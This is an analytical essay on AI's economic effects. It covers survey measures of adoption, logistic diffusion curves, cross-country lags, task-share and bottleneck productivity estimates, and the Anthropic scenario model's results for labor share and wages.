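A flat productivity series could therefore mean that firms are investing heavily in reorganization or that they are getting little from the technology. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese article, reports the results of a survey of executives at about 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms between November 2025 and January 2026. In the survey, 69 percent of firms used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Those answers are consistent with both the bottom of a J-curve and a technology that never raises productivity, so the J-curve alone is no reason to expect a boom.

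### Is software different?

AI software reaches its users through networks and devices they already have, which is the main reason to expect a shorter lag than for electric motors. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the adoption of generative AI with that of personal computers and the internet, measuring each from its first mass-market product. Workers adopted generative AI as fast as they had adopted the PC, and adoption at work and home combined was faster than for either earlier technology. Unlike electric motors, AI can also help with its own adoption, for example by writing the code that connects it to a company's records.

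On the other hand, the delay in David's history came mostly from the factories rather than the electricity supply. A firm can buy an AI subscription in minutes and still need years to decide which jobs to change, who is responsible for mistakes and what to do with its existing systems. The PC is a mixed precedent too, since American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s, about 15 years after IBM's first PC went on sale. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of small firms in which 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. All the firms had been through a Goldman Sachs business program, so they are probably keener adopters than most.

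Adoption time seems to depend more on how much the work has to change than on whether the technology is physical or digital. Hybrid seed was physical, but it went into the same fields and spread within a few years. AI that helps people do their existing jobs resembles the seed, while AI that takes over a whole process resembles the motor, at least until it is good enough to manage the reorganization itself. The lags seen with older technologies are therefore probably too long for work done entirely on computers, but more relevant where adoption requires new buildings, machines or power plants.

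*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the Coefficient Giving note that also gives the formula for growth under full automation, makes a similar distinction. It allows a few years for AI research and software-heavy industries, and roughly another decade for construction, power, factories, regulation and changes in how firms work. Because these phases overlap, it sets the whole transition in leading economies at 15 years. That figure is a judgment, and the accompanying calculator lets users choose anything from 5 to 30 years.

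### What the surveys count

The largest American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers a sample of 1.2 million businesses in rotation, with results published every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by number of employees, the figure was 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026).

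Adoption has risen since then. The Census series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* rises from 17.3 percent of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), about 40 percent of firms in the information sector used AI in the spring, compared with 14 percent in retail. Firms have predicted their own adoption well over short periods. In the winter survey they expected the rate to reach 22 percent within six months, and in late July it was 21.8 percent.

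The Census Bureau has changed its question twice, so the older figures don't form one series. Until November 2025, it asked only whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services. It then broadened the question to cover any business function. Just after that change, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used responses to the old question to report that employment-weighted use had slipped to 11 percent, and called demand flimsy. The steady rise through 2026 suggests that this judgment was premature.

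In October 2026, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, and the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. But among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent, so the dip is poor evidence of a slowdown. The low response rate is a larger worry. Bonney and colleagues acknowledge that only about 10 percent of firms responded during the winter survey, and the other 90 percent may use AI more or less than those that did.

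Other surveys give much higher numbers. Allen cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, which implies that 78 percent of the labor force works at firms that have adopted AI. Allen attributes most of the variation between surveys to whom they sample and what they count. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18 to only 32 percent, leaving about three quarters of the gap to 78 percent unexplained. Differences in wording and who answers probably explain much of the rest, since senior executives may know more about their firms' use of AI or feel pressure to report it.

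Two other sources measure adoption differently. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites the share of American businesses on the spending platform Ramp that pay for an AI product in a given month. This share includes businesses whose subscriptions nobody uses and leaves out those that use only free tools. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp) reports a Gallup survey that asked employees whether their organization has integrated AI, and one in five could not answer.

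### From firms that use AI to work done with AI

The share of firms using AI is much larger than the share of work they do with it. If 40 of a firm's 100 workers each use AI for 5 percent of their hours, AI is involved in only 2 percent of the firm's working hours. Yet the whole firm counts as an adopter, and an employment-weighted adoption rate includes all 100 workers.

The surveys show that more firms and workers use AI than use it heavily. In Bonney and colleagues' data, 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Allen reports that 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12 percent used it daily. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that generative AI assisted only 1 to 5 percent of all working hours in late 2024, when 23 percent of workers had used it in the previous week. Weekly use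 had risen to 39 percent by the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog.

Use is also uneven among people with similar jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in 80 percent of occupations, and for 40 percent of job tasks, at least one in five workers uses generative AI. At least half of workers use it for less than 3 percent of the tasks studied, according to the researchers' column for the St. Louis Fed. Measures of which jobs AI could help with explain only about half of the variation in who uses it.

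A different approach starts from records of AI use. Massenkoff and McCrory's "observed exposure" is the share of an occupation's task time that goes to tasks for which people make significant use of Claude at work, with a task counted at half weight if Claude only assists. Korinek and colleagues report averages of 22 percent for cognitive occupations, 1 percent for all others and 14 percent overall, using data from late 2025. These figures show which kinds of task people use AI for, but not how often they use it when they do those tasks, so 14 percent is not the share of work done with AI.

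Korinek and colleagues estimate how much of the economy's work AI handles by multiplying the affected tasks' share of that work, 14 percent, by the share of cases within those tasks in which people use AI. They set the second share at 10 percent for mid-2026, which gives a result of 1.4 percent. The 10 percent is well below the Census figures because adopting firms use AI for few tasks and only some of the time. Adjusting downward is right, but no survey measures how large the adjustment should be.

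That starting value may be too low. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming based on workers' own reports, puts the working hours saved by generative AI at 2.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. If AI handled only 1.4 percent of all work, it could save at most 1.4 percent of hours. Workers may overestimate their savings, as people often do when judging their own productivity, but observed exposure is also conservative, because it gives many uses half weight or none. No one has measured the hours directly, so the true starting value could easily be twice the value used in the model.

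| What the measure counts | Period | Reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at firms that use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78 percent | Allen |
| Businesses on Ramp that paid for an AI product | September 2026 | 56 percent | Benaich |
| Employees who say their organization has integrated AI | Second quarter of 2026 | 47 percent | Kemp |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | Second quarter of 2026 | 39 percent | FRED Blog |
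| Firms that used AI, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32 percent | Bonney and colleagues |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Early October 2026 | 25 percent | Kent Applied |
| Task time in tasks that Claude has reached | Late 2025 | 14 percent | Korinek and colleagues |
| Workers who used generative AI daily for work | November 2025 | 12 percent | Allen |
| Working hours saved by generative AI | First quarter of 2026 | 2 percent | Bick and colleagues |

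### The logistic curve and its slope

Modelers usually project adoption with the logistic curve, which Griliches fitted to the adoption of hybrid corn. The curve is d(t) = C/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where d is the share adopted at time t, C is the ceiling, m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and k is the slope. The ratio of those who have adopted to those who still will, d/(C − d), grows by the same factor, e^k, every year. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up until it reaches half the ceiling, and then slows down.

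One explanation for this shape is contagion. People learn from users, so adoption is fastest when there are many users and many non-users. Latham-Proença derives the same curve from costs. In the model, machines become cheaper at a steady rate, and a firm automates each task once a machine can do it for less than a worker. If a few tasks are very easy to automate, a few are very hard and most are in between, firms automate slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The slope is the rate at which costs fall divided by the spread of task difficulty.

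Latham-Proença doubts that anyone can measure those two quantities well enough to use them. A simpler method is to fix the ceiling and two points on the curve. If adoption is d₁ now and d₂ after T years, the slope is

k = (1/T) × ln[(d₂/(C − d₂)) ÷ (d₁/(C − d₁))].

In the Census data, 17.3 percent of firms used AI in mid-November 2025 and 24.6 percent did in early October 2026, 0.88 years later. A logistic curve through both readings with a ceiling of 100 percent has a slope of 0.50 a year. On that curve, adoption would take nearly nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent, about twice as long as Iowa's farmers needed, and 71 percent of firms would use AI by October 2030. With a ceiling of 50 percent, the slope is 0.69 and the forecast for the same month is 47 percent. Both curves fit the two readings exactly, so the data cannot show which ceiling is right until adoption starts to slow.

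Korinek and colleagues assume the second point. Their adoption curve starts at 10 percent in mid-2026, has a ceiling of 100 percent, and reaches 20, 40 or 60 percent at the beginning of 2030, depending on the scenario. The resulting slopes of 0.23, 0.51 and 0.74 a year are no better supported than those 2030 values. An error in the starting point would also change the slopes. If people already used AI in 20 percent of cases in mid-2026, the slope needed to reach 40 percent by 2030 would fall from 0.51 to 0.28.

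### The lag between rich and poor countries

Cost also helps explain why poorer countries adopt later. High interest rates, unreliable power or a shortage of engineers often make machines more expensive to finance and run there, and the labor they would replace is cheaper, so firms wait until machine costs have fallen further. In Latham-Proença's model, the lag is h × log₂(R), where h is the time machine costs take to halve and R is the ratio of machine costs to labor costs in the poorer country divided by the same ratio in the richer one. If machines cost twice as much to use in the poorer country and labor costs a fifth as much for the same output, R is 10. If machine costs halve every three years, the lag is 3 × 3.3, or about 10 years.

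If costs fall at the same rate everywhere and both countries have the same mix of tasks, the lag is the same for every task. The poorer country's adoption curve then has the same shape as the leader's but starts 10 years later.

Latham-Proença bases the central value of 10 years on Comin and Mestieri's 2018 study of 25 technologies in 139 countries. Measured from invention, the average lag is 42 years for all the technologies, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Rich countries also had to wait after each invention, so the useful number is the gap between early and late adopters. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is about 6 years for the internet and personal computers and 8 for cellphones. Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries also use a technology less intensively after it arrives. Latham-Proença also uses a cost formula as a cross-check, but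 it adds no evidence because the formula's tenfold cost ratio was itself derived from the 10-year lag.

A modest lag has a large effect if AI makes growth very fast. In the central scenario, AI gradually adds 16 percentage points to annual growth over 15 years, and a developing country receives the same boost 10 years late. Without the lag, its income in year 25 would be almost five times as high (e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95). With a 5-year lag, the ratio eventually reaches 2.2. The gap stops widening once both paths have the full boost, but the model has no mechanism to close it. The gap is large mostly because of the growth assumption. If AI added only 1 percentage point to annual growth, a 10-year lag would leave a gap of about 10 percent.

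The lag and the speed of the transition both depend on how fast machine costs fall. If costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the lag would fall to 5 years and the transition in leading countries would take half as long. A model that combines a very fast transition with a long lag therefore needs another reason for the delay, such as a world shortage of machines in which high-wage countries get them first.

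Some countries may never catch up in how much they use a technology. Comin and Mestieri found that after a technology arrives, non-Western countries use it on average 47 percent as intensively as Western ones, and that this gap has widened over two centuries while arrival lags have shrunk. A lasting shortfall lowers the ceiling of the adoption curve, so a model cannot reproduce it by adding years of lag.

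## How much output rises: gain per task and bottlenecks

The cost of late arrival or slow adoption depends on how much AI raises output once firms use it. If AI adds 1 percent to output, a one-year delay costs about 1 percent of a year's output. If AI doubles output, the same delay costs a full year's output at the level the economy would reach without AI. Published estimates span an even wider range. The small ones mostly come from a formula that multiplies the share of work AI affects by the saving on that work, and the large ones come from simulations in which AI takes over most tasks.

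### The task-share formula

Suppose an economy spends $100 on production, including $4.60 on tasks that firms hand to AI or do with its help. If AI makes those tasks 14.4 percent cheaper, the same output costs 66 cents less, and the freed labor and capital can produce about 0.66 percent more. This calculation applies Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's share of GDP.

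Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses these numbers for the United States over ten years. The $4.60 combines two estimates, that AI could affect 20 percent of work and that using it would pay for 23 percent of that. The 14.4 percent combines a 27 percent saving in labor costs with labor's 53.5 percent share of the cost of the affected tasks. The full formula is

TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share worth automating × labor cost saving × labor's share of costs.

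Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other values into the same formula and get ten times as much.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20 percent | 60 percent | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23 percent | 50 percent | 2.2 |
| Saving in labor costs | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 1.07 |
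| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 |

The tenfold gap is the product of the ratios. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for almost half of it, the share worth automating for a third, and the cost saving for about a sixth. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares these inputs. It also applies the formula to the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios and gets gains of 0.7, 3.2 and 14.4 percent by 2030.

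### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The exposure figures come from different methods. Eloundou and colleagues, Acemoglu's source, judged how much of each task in a job AI could do, partly using GPT-4. Pizzinelli and colleagues, the source of the 60 percent, started from the human abilities that jobs require. They did not weight their result by GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that weighting would change little. The figures also depend on the threshold for counting a job as exposed. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which applies the same formula, counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

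Bick, Blandin and colleagues find that generative AI already has many users in 40 percent of job tasks. This suggests that 20 percent is too low, though some of those uses may save little time.

Both estimates of the share of tasks worth automating start from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who calculated that AI would pay for itself in 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu's main estimate holds that figure constant for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent within the decade. A fall of 50 percent a year would raise it to about 80 percent. Their assumption of falling costs is more plausible, since AI is unlikely to cost the same in 2034 as in 2024.

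Computer vision may still be a poor guide to language models. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, note that training or fine-tuning a system is a fixed cost, so whether AI is cheaper than a worker depends on how much of the task there is to do. A factory that needs its own inspection system pays that cost alone, while millions of customers share the cost of training a chatbot.

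The estimates of cost savings come from a few experiments. Acemoglu averages a 40 percent gain in professional writing with a 14 percent gain in customer service. Aghion and Bunel add a 56 percent gain in programming and use a later figure of about 25 percent for customer service. Both papers treat a productivity gain as an equal cut in labor costs, which overstates the savings. If workers produce 40 percent more per hour, labor cost per unit falls by only 29 percent (1 − 1/1.4).

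Acemoglu suspects that even 27 percent is too generous, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. In a variant, at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks are easy and the rest yield a quarter of the gain, which lowers the total to 0.53 percent. Acemoglu calls the assumptions behind this split speculative.

With 40 percent exposure, 50 percent of it worth automating, and Acemoglu's other two inputs, the formula gives 2.9 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel settle on 0.68 percentage points a year, but their ranges for the inputs give results from 0.07 to 1.24.

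GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity encourages investment. Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of 0.93 to 1.16 percent, or up to 1.56 percent if firms invest as they did for earlier automation. The additional capital adds nothing to welfare in this calculation because people consume less to fund it. In one very speculative example from Acemoglu, AI raises GDP by 2 percent but lowers welfare by 0.72 percent through manipulative products and computer attacks.

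### What the formula leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole macroeconomic effect but leaves out its most important channels. The main omission is AI's effect on scientific research. Acemoglu judged in 2024 that AI was unlikely to transform research within ten years, but recent signs that AI is speeding up its own development make that judgment harder to defend. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound, although weak competition among AI suppliers could push the true figure down.

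The formula also treats every affected task alike. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the arrangement of tasks matters as well as their number. If AI can do four consecutive steps of a ten-step process, a worker can hand over the whole block and check it once, but if the four steps are scattered, someone has to prepare the input and check the output each time.

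Aghion and Bunel base a second estimate on history instead of task inputs. Labor productivity in Europe grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster in 1921–1932, as electricity spread through industry, than before the First World War. American productivity grew 0.8 points a year faster in 1996–2007, during the computer boom, than in the preceding decade. They expect AI to add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year to productivity growth.

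This comparison credits each acceleration entirely to one technology, which David's estimate for electric motors in America does not support. The predicted timing also depends on the starting date chosen. Aghion and Bunel count a thirty-year lag from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which puts the boom in the 2020s. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put it in the 2050s.

### Bottlenecks

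Hulten's theorem applies to small savings. When AI makes a large share of tasks very cheap, the other tasks hold output back, and the elasticity of substitution across tasks, here called s, starts to matter. Suppose the affected tasks make up a share f of costs, and their cost falls to a fraction c of its old level. If labor and capital can move freely between tasks, output rises by the factor

[f × c^(1−s) + 1 − f]^(1/(s−1)).

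For small savings, this gives nearly the same answer as the task-share formula, whatever s is. If the tasks become free (c = 0) and s is below one, the factor reaches its ceiling of (1 − f)^(1/(s−1)). With half of all tasks free and s = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2) = 4. The table shows how much output multiplies when AI affects half of all tasks.

| New cost of the affected tasks | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.606 |
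|---|---|---|---|
| Half the old cost | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| A tenth of the old cost | 2.08 | 2.31 | 2.46 |
| Free | 2.69 | 4.00 | 5.81 |

The elasticity, s, matters if AI can do these tasks for almost nothing, because raising s from 0.3 to 0.606 more than doubles the ceiling. If AI only halves the cost of the tasks, the elasticity makes little difference.

The ceiling of 4 comes from two doublings of output. Workers from the free tasks move to the remaining tasks, doubling the labor on each. The unlimited supply of the free tasks then doubles output again. If no workers move, only the second doubling happens, and the general ceiling falls to (1 − f)^(s/(s−1)).

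Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this version in a thought experiment where AI does half of all labor's work, worth a third of GDP, at no cost. With s = 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.19, close to the 18 percent gain they report. If all the resources from those tasks could move to the remaining ones, the gain would be 78 percent. The real figure would fall in between, since some displaced office workers could become nurses or electricians, but only after retraining. If software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, became free to produce and nobody moved to other work, output would rise by about 2 percent at s = 0.5, and less at 0.3.

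### What is known about the elasticity

No one has measured how easily tasks substitute for each other in an economy where AI does many of them for almost nothing. The most direct evidence comes from Anders Humlum's study of industrial robots in Denmark, which estimates an elasticity of substitution between occupations of about 0.5. That estimate covers manufacturing firms in one small country, and each occupation includes many tasks.

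Jones and Tonetti infer their value of 0.3 from estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3 in a meta-analysis, while Young finds 0.4 to 0.5 and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. When machines become cheaper, firms also give them new tasks, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these estimates as upper limits on s. The estimates do not establish a value of 0.3, because s could be lower, such as 0.1, or, if the limit is 0.7, higher, such as 0.5.

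Their other evidence is that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If tasks could easily substitute for each other, firms would have shifted spending toward the tasks that computers made cheap, and the share would have grown. The decline supports an elasticity of substitution below one but is consistent with both 0.3 and 0.6. The share rose during the late 1990s, which fits an elasticity below one only if computers were taking over new tasks quickly enough to offset their falling price.

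The elasticity may also depend on how much time there is to adjust. A hospital that gets free diagnoses tomorrow still needs the same nurses, but over ten years it can redesign its care around the free diagnoses. If so, estimates from short periods would overstate the bottlenecks to long-run growth.

### Bottlenecks that AI gradually removes

Jones and Tonetti also build a model in which the set of automated tasks grows. They first use historical data to estimate that, in American private business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, later TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower, because the tasks left to people would have limited total output.

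These estimates rely on OpenAI's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when firms automated them. According to its answers, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Changing s has a smaller effect, with a minimum of 2.2 points at s = 0.1 and 6.2 at s = 0.5.

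For the future, the model adds a feedback loop in which higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. If machines keep improving at the rate found for private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In this fast version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. The fast version also starts with growth of 4.2 percent, so its dates assume an acceleration that had not happened by the simulation's start date.

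In the central case, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Whether growth eventually explodes then depends on a measure of increasing returns, approximately

(0.5 + x/(1 − s))/3,

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in people's own productivity, and 3 is the growth rate of output. Above 1, growth accelerates without limit. With the historical x of 1.7 and s = 0.3, the result is 0.98. With s = 0.5 it is 1.3, and the crossing point is at about 0.32. The slow version therefore avoids an eventual explosion only because of an elasticity that the evidence cannot separate from 0.5. The approach could still take many decades, since even the computer version, with a value of about 2, needs 40 years to remove its bottlenecks.

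Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains must wait until AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links. Other economists put more weight on the research loop. Jones and Tonetti list the model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek among several in which automating both production and research could lead to explosive growth. Economists disagree about how long the remaining human tasks slow the loop down more than about whether it exists.

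Another objection is that the list of tasks is fixed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, partly because AI may be more general than machines that take over one task at a time. Jones and Tonetti allow new ways of doing old tasks, such as plowing with a tractor instead of an ox. They leave out new tasks because, when every task is essential, adding one can lower output. That follows from their production function, but it fits poorly with the fact that firms can ignore new tasks that don't pay.

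The projections are also still changing. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gain by 2060 at 19 percent rather than 13. In the version that Bayesian Investor discusses, growth in the fastest case reaches 13 percent by 2040, compared with just under 10 percent in the March draft.

### GATE and the speed of automation

Epoch AI built a model that begins with computing power. *GATE* (2025) has three linked parts:

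- Investment in chips, data centers and research produces effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them.
- Those workers, together with people and capital, produce output, and part of the output pays for more AI.

In the model, an imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses investment to maximize the discounted value of consumption. Building computing capacity or other capital quickly costs extra, which slows expansion. Users can either let displaced workers move freely to other tasks or assume they leave work permanently. AI is the only source of productivity growth.

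GATE's default substitution parameter is −0.65, which corresponds to s = 1/1.65, or 0.606. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth exceeds 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that result extremely unlikely and say they designed the model for qualitative insight.

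Under the bottleneck formula with s = 0.606, making 30 percent of tasks free multiplies what labor's tasks produce by at most 0.7^(−2.54), or about 2.5. That is growth of up to 20 percent a year if it is spread over 5 years, but less than 5 percent a year over 20 years. An elasticity of 0.606 is at the high end of the evidence, but the assumptions that make automation so fast are more doubtful. GATE puts AI to work almost as soon as it is capable, without the years that firms need to reorganize, and has no separate constraint from robotics.

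The model also puts the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project promised over several years. Either investors were missing a very large opportunity, or the model overstates how much automation a dollar of computing buys and how soon it pays off. Potlogea and Ho cannot identify the main cause. A single wrong growth figure isn't enough to identify it, because a higher compute requirement, slower adoption and costlier expansion would all lower growth.

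Epoch added three optional assumptions to its model that slow growth: developers may fail to capture the full value of their research, investors may be unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers may be unable to change tasks. With all three switched on, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho therefore find confident skepticism about explosive growth hard to justify. These three assumptions alone do not prevent explosive growth in the model, but every run keeps the same basic link from computing power to automation, which is the part of the model with the least evidence.

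### Ranges and expert forecasts

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, simulates 1,000 economies from 2025 to 2045 with different inputs, which shows the range of outcomes better than a single default would. In a "Tool World," AI only assists people. In an "Agent World," AI agents also work on their own and can replace people completely, in research as well as production.

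| Scenario | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Tool World | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Agent World | 5.8 percent | 4.6 percent |

In the Agent World, output in 2045 averages 3.7 times what it would be without AI, but a few runs with enormous growth pull this average up. At the median growth rates, the ratio is (1.046/1.018)^20, or about 1.7. A planner who uses the average relies mostly on the extreme runs, which Sytsma warns would probably trigger changes that the model leaves out.

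Sytsma grades the evidence for every input, from well established to pure speculation. The most influential input, the number of AI workers that a unit of computing can support, ranges from 0.00001 to 0.01, a factor of a thousand, and Sytsma lists it as having no direct evidence. The next most influential is the share of GDP invested in computing, which ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent. The spread of results reflects these chosen ranges and is not a probability forecast. The model also excludes task bottlenecks by design, since its AI workers are perfect substitutes for human workers.

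Experts can account for obstacles that a model omits, although their forecasts are judgments. Asking them to forecast growth under a specified level of AI capability is especially useful because it separates disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about its economic effects. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey of economists, technology workers and professional forecasters who expected significant advances in capability by 2030. In the fastest scenarios, they thought AI could raise American growth to levels not seen since World War II and reduce the share of people in the labor force. "Levels not seen since World War II" could mean a wide range of growth rates, since American output grew by more than 15 percent a year at the height of the war and by roughly 4 percent a year in the two decades after it.

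## Labor's share and wages in a model with published parameters

Higher output benefits workers only if enough of it reaches them as pay. Korinek and colleagues calculate how the gains divide between workers and owners of capital, and among groups of workers, in the scenario model that the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. Their paper lists every parameter with its source, and an online version lets readers change the main ones, so readers can trace each result to its assumptions. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which develops Claude and therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. Outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

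### From automated tasks to wages

The model covers the United States up to the start of 2030 and compares each scenario with a no-AI path on which output grows by 2 percent a year. It divides workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), where AI can do some of the work, and all other occupations, where it can't.

The paper measures work in instances, each a single performance of a task, such as one contract review. In the middle scenario, "substantial change," AI is used in 12 of every 100 instances by 2030. It replaces the worker in 9 and helps the worker in 3, and in both cases the instance costs 36 percent less. For every four tasks that AI automates, one new task appears for people. Workers therefore lose 9 instances and gain 2.25, a net loss of 6.75 per 100.

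When a machine takes over an instance, the entire wage bill for it moves to capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. This transfer drives the fall in the labor share, and the cost saving determines how much richer the country becomes. In the extreme scenario, AI replaces workers in 27 of every 100 instances and creates no new tasks. Workers used to earn 16.2 percent of output from those instances, which is 27 percent of their 60 percent share. The cost of the instances falls by 55 percent. Because the model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, spending on them falls with the square root of their cost, to 10.9 percent of output. That spending now goes to capital, whose share rises from 40 to 50.9 percent. Capital also becomes scarcer and its rental price rises by 16 percent, which multiplies its share by the square root of 1.16, bringing it to about 55 percent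 and leaving labor with about 45 percent.

The effect on the average wage depends on how easily the economy can add capital, which here means mostly computing equipment. If any amount were available at the old rental price, owners of capital would earn the same return as before and workers would get the whole productivity gain, which would raise the average wage by 5.5 percent in the substantial scenario. The model instead assumes that a 1 percent rise in the rental price brings in 3 percent more capital. Automation increases demand for capital, which raises its rental price by 4.6 percent. Each 1 percent of that increase takes at least two thirds of a percent off the wage, so the average wage rises by only 1.9 percent before the model accounts for unemployment.

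Cognitive workers do worse than average because firms need fewer of them. They could all keep their jobs if their pay dropped far enough at once, but in the model pay falls only halfway to that level in a year, so firms lay off the workers they don't want at the current wage. Those workers look for jobs in both groups of occupations but are much less likely to find one outside their old group, and the growing occupations advertise new jobs only gradually. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations shed workers faster than the others hire them.

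AI also speeds up research in this model, but only because a richer economy has a larger research budget. By 2030 this raises the stock of ideas by 0.6 percent, even in the extreme scenario. Research does not improve the AI itself, so any self-improvement has to enter through the assumed gain per task. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the page that presents the model to the public, more than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technology.

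### Where the parameter values come from

| Parameter | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect in 2030 | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent | Assumption, guided by ratings of what AI could do |
| Share of those instances in which people use AI in 2030 | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent | Assumption |
| Productivity gain per instance in 2030 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent | Field trials for the starting values, then assumption |
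| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent | Assumption; the low end matches chat use of Claude |
| New tasks per automated task (reinstatement ratio) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Historical estimate for 0.5, assumption for the rest |
| Success of a job search outside the old group (search discount) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Measurement for 0.17, assumption for the rest |
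| Share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent | Assumption |
| Wage rigidity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Judgment from conflicting evidence |
| Elasticity of capital supply | 3 | 3 | 3 | Judgment, from another theoretical model |

The best evidence concerns the labor market before AI. In the Current Population Survey for 2010 to 2019, each month about 22 percent of unemployed people found a job, while 0.84 percent of employed cognitive workers and 1.84 percent of other workers became unemployed.

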